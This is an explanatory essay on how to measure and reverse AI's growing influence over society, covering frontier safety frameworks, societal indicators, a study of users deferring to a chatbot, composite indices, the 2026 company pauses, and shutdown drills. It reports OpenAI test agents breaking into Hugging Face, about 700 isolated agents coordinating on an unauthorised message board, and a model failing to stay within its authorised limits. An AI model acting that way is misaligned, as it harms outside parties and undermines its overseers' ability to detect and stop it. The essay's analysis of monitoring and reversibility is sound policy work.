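In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the agents had met OpenAI's Critical definition on a plain reading, because they had worked through a weekend on their own and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed, and the definition uses words open to dispute, such as "many" and "all". The company first gave the Critical rating, its highest, to a different model, GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began releasing that model two days later with stronger safeguards.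 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar areas, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm.

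OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind. The first version of its Preparedness Framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest (thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). This is close to the skill that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted machines would not develop. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

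Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. A slow loss of human influence would not meet this definition, because it might never produce such an incident.

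### Do any laws or proposals limit combined influence?

Definitions of superintelligence also describe what a system can do. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing systems that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them. The statement mentions disempowerment and economic obsolescence as reasons for concern but sets no threshold for either.

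The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that evade human control. The bill also lists significant erosion of economic competition and healthy labour markets among the harms that officials should look for. This comes closer than the definition to describing society as a whole, but the bill sets no level at which erosion becomes significant.

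Under the European Union's AI Act, reach is one factor regulators consider when they decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They presume that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a model designated as a systemic risk has further duties, such as testing it and reporting incidents, but the Act does not limit how widely the model can be used.

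None of these documents limits the combined economic or political influence of AI systems. US banking law limits the share a single company can acquire. It generally forbids a bank to buy another if the merged bank would hold more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. A similar rule might stop one supplier's models from handling more than a tenth of all payments or advising more than a tenth of ministries. That would prevent dependence on a single company, but ten suppliers could each stay within the limit and together handle every payment and advise every ministry, so preserving a share for people would require a limit on all AI systems combined.

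Recent proposals from the companies still focus on models. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's accompanying economic proposals included wage insurance and capital accounts. These would compensate people for AI's economic effects but would not limit how much of the economy AI could run.

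OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

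perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, would be an odd measure of superiority over people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. Developers could still use perplexity to compare one model with the next, which may be all that a shared speed limit requires. A limit on perplexity would not restrict how many copies of a model run or what they control.

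### What could be counted in a whole society?

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. No institution yet publishes a set of them regularly, but some data exist for a few of the indicators.

The proposed economic measure is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and AI companies' revenue is a poor substitute for the reasons given earlier. Labour's share of income is easier to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Much of the decline happened in the 2000s, before modern AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much machines have displaced people.

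They would also track unsupervised spending by AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Both require a judgement about supervision. If a manager approves an AI system's budget of $1 million once a month and never looks at the purchases, an accountant could record the whole sum as supervised or none of it. People can also keep firm control when machines make a high share of decisions. By common estimates, trading programs account for about half of US share trading, but in March 2020 automatic rules that people had written stopped the whole market four times, for 15 minutes each.

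One proposed measure of AI's dominance in culture is how much widely consumed content it creates. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of the music it received each day but only about 0.5% of plays, and it judged most of that 0.5% fraudulent. An indicator based on uploads would therefore be almost 70 times as high as one based on listening. Neither indicator would count a song whose human writer took every idea from a chatbot.

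Kulveit and colleagues would also measure relationships between people and AI. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one regularly. These figures count a teenager who asks a fictional character for jokes the same way as one who has stopped talking to friends, so they measure how common the relationships are better than how deep they are.

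The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, on the theory that people lose influence over laws they cannot understand. But laws were getting longer long before machines could write them. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 71,000 pages in 1975 to more than 180,000 by 2020. Another indicator is AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. An early measurement of this kind is the estimate that language models wrote or substantially altered 14% of the text in UN press releases, although drafting a press release is very different from setting policy.

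Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how well democratic processes influence outcomes. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after controlling for the views of the wealthy and of interest groups. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, this measure of democratic influence was already near its worst value before AI had any part in government.

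Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this missing reference point. Nobody knows what level of human influence is normal, or how far it could fall before people could no longer recover it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, and suggests tracking it over time with methods like those of long-running population studies. These methods would need measurements from before the change, so governments would have to start collecting them while people are still clearly in charge.

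### Deference in private conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct measurement so far, but it concerns individuals. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers count a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. One chat rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to any of these results. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and checked for signs that harm had actually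 occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted.

| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

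Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates still affect many people. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problems are also concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

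The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be more than one level out only on the severe cases. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. People who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so, which would make the rates of actual harm too low.

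In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favorably than average, including those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

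The study's definition of disempowerment concerns how people act within their circumstances, so its findings do not measure who controls society. The researchers say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. If machines ran every government and company, and people understood this perfectly and lived by their own values where they still could, the study would find no disempowerment. Conversely, a million people could let a chatbot write their messages to former partners without changing who governs.

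Private deference could affect society if many people deferred to the same system about the same public question. Suppose 10,000 voters each follow an AI's advice in an election between two parties. If each voter's advice is independent and equally likely to favour either party, the votes mostly cancel out and the winner's margin is typically about 100 votes. If every voter consults one model that always favours the same party, the margin is 10,000. Deference is equal in both cases, so researchers would also need to measure how similar the advice was.

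Sharma and colleagues suggest a slower route, in which teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects the human members' values less well. Economic and cultural life could then drift away from what people want, even though a person took part in every decision. Their data cover consumer chats, not the output of firms, so they do not test this.

### Combining the fields into one number

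An index could combine separate measurements, but the result can depend on how it combines them. Suppose machines make 90% of important economic decisions, 20% of political ones and 80% of scientific ones. These shares are invented and could not be calculated from current data.

The arithmetic mean adds the three shares and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

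(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.144^(1/3) ≈ 0.52

The minimum takes the lowest share. The table also shows what would happen if people took back all political decisions, to show how much of a veto each rule gives human politics.

| Rule | Index | Index if machines' political share were 0 | Assumption about politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.57 | No veto: machine control elsewhere makes up for human control of politics |
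| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0 | Partial veto: complete human control blocks dominance, but incomplete control only reduces it |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0 | Full veto: machines dominate only as far as they control politics |

If dominance begins at 0.5, machines have passed it under the first two rules and are far below it under the third. Raising machines' economic share from 90% to 100% increases the arithmetic mean to 0.67 and the geometric mean to 0.54, but does not change the minimum. All three rules weight the fields equally, so under each rule a low score in economics or science can prevent dominance in the same way as a low score in politics.

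The United Nations faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, partly so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income. That change reflected a judgement about what people need, whereas the choice here depends on the factual question of whether a government that people control can overrule an economy that machines run.

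Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws and institutions to keep limiting what machines do, which supports using a figure near the minimum. Kulveit and colleagues' account supports a higher figure. If machine-run companies could pay for campaigns and lobbying as the tobacco industry did, people might fill four-fifths of political posts and still do what the companies wanted. One might then use the maximum, 0.9, assuming that control of one field eventually brings control of the rest.

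*Memetic Capture* (2026) implies that the index omits the most important field, culture. It argues that culture underlies the other systems because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, adding culture as a fourth share would not be enough, since a change in culture would also change what human control of politics meant. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Experiments give less clear support. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for about three months around the 2020 US election, and found no significant change in their political polarisation. Three months may be too short to detect a change in values that takes a decade.

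An index also doesn't show which decisions make up each share. Machines that make 20% of political decisions might handle parking permits and park maintenance, or they might command the army. Indices of national power have the same weakness, since they count soldiers and steel without showing whether a government can use them. Testing the veto directly, by checking whether people can take a decision back, would be more informative.

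### Could people stop or replace the systems?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The paper concedes that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate. It also notes that people who delegate a great deal may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Testing whether these still work does not require a scale, because an attempt to withdraw a system either succeeds or fails.

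The harm from switching off an AI system depends on how long society can manage without it and how long people need to put a substitute in place. Suppose an AI system orders the food for a country's shops. The shops hold three days of stock, and ordering by hand would take ten days to set up. The government could lawfully switch the system off, but the shops would then be empty for a week, so no minister would do it. If the shops kept enough trained staff to restore manual ordering in two days, the government could easily stop the system, even if it were just as capable.

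Accidents give some idea of these costs. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days, while some rivals recovered much sooner. Organisations using the same software can evidently differ greatly in how well they cope without it.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose. Withdrawing ChatGPT did little lasting harm, but partly because people went on using it. Few organisations had also built their work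 around chatbots at the time.

The Horizon case shows that even a lawful and technically simple reversal can take decades. The Post Office could have stopped relying on the software's figures at any time, but the people with authority did not accept that anything was wrong. Parliament did not overturn most of the convictions until 2024, and compensation has cost more than £1 billion.

### The pauses of 2026

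The strongest recent evidence that people can still stop advanced systems comes from the companies that build them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security measures came at great cost and greatly delayed its research. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

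The pause after September's filter breach lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later disclosures. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, discusses both decisions. Shelving a product it had already paid to develop is better evidence of the company's control than a promise to do so would be.

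OpenAI now has a system, the Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone must first know that the order is needed. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out that they were probably its own until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, after exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorised. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that copies could coordinate, although these agents were attacking one company during a test, not resisting being switched off.

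OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Monitoring helps keep systems stoppable, but a competitor could save money by going without it.

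These pauses mainly affected research and unreleased models. No hospital or ministry depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it is weak evidence that a country could withdraw a system that ran its payments. The Control Room also works only on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it could not be used to stop an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

### Would competition let them?

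The ability to stop development is of little use if a company believes it can't risk stopping. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025, saying it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a comparable one. Under such rules, each company's restraint depends on what the others do, and none may be willing to pause first.

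The companies acted more cautiously in 2026 than these rules suggest. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and by the end of November it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World. Competition seems to have weakened the companies' promises about long pauses more than their willingness to take short ones.

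Suppose two companies start level, and one pauses and makes no progress while its rival's capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. After the pause, the rival's capability is 2^(L/d) times the other company's, where L is the length of the pause and d is the doubling time.

| Length of pause | Rival's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
| 11 days | about 6% |
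| 6 weeks | about 27% |
| 1 year | about eightfold |

This probably exaggerates how much a company loses by pausing, since it can continue other research while training stops and can copy some of what its rival learns. A company loses so little in an 11-day pause that the pause is almost no evidence of whether it would stop for a year. OpenAI's restraint was also brief in one respect, since Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2026.

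Governments could remove much of this pressure by making every company pause together, if they were willing to. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Countries that agreed to pause would also each need to verify that the others had stopped.

### Testing reversibility before it is needed

Governments could measure reversibility through drills, much as banks test whether they can operate after losing a data centre. A tax office, hospital or army unit would work without its AI systems for a week, without most staff being warned. Observers would record how long people took to stop the systems, how much normal work they completed, what it cost, and whether anyone secretly kept using AI. Repeating the drill every year would produce the time series that Kulveit and colleagues' indicators lack. If an office completed 90% of its normal work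 in the first year and 40% in the fifth, its dependence would have grown even if the AI had not improved.

Separate drills could miss the ways institutions depend on each other's AI. A hospital might manage without its own AI as long as its suppliers, its bank and the electricity grid kept theirs. Occasional regional drills would have to include all of them, starting with short stoppages at quiet times to limit the risks. Organisers would also need to plan the exercise without AI, or they might leave out the systems that nobody knew how to replace.

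A failed drill would not prove that machines dominated, since people can depend on a technology, such as electricity, and still control it. The AI systems would have to provide a service that people could not do without and also make consequential choices that people could not change. Observers could test for this by adding an instruction that the systems had advised against. If the systems carried it out, people would still be directing them, despite depending on them. If the systems did not, and the country could not replace them before its reserves ran out, people would have lost control of that service, regardless of who legally owned it.
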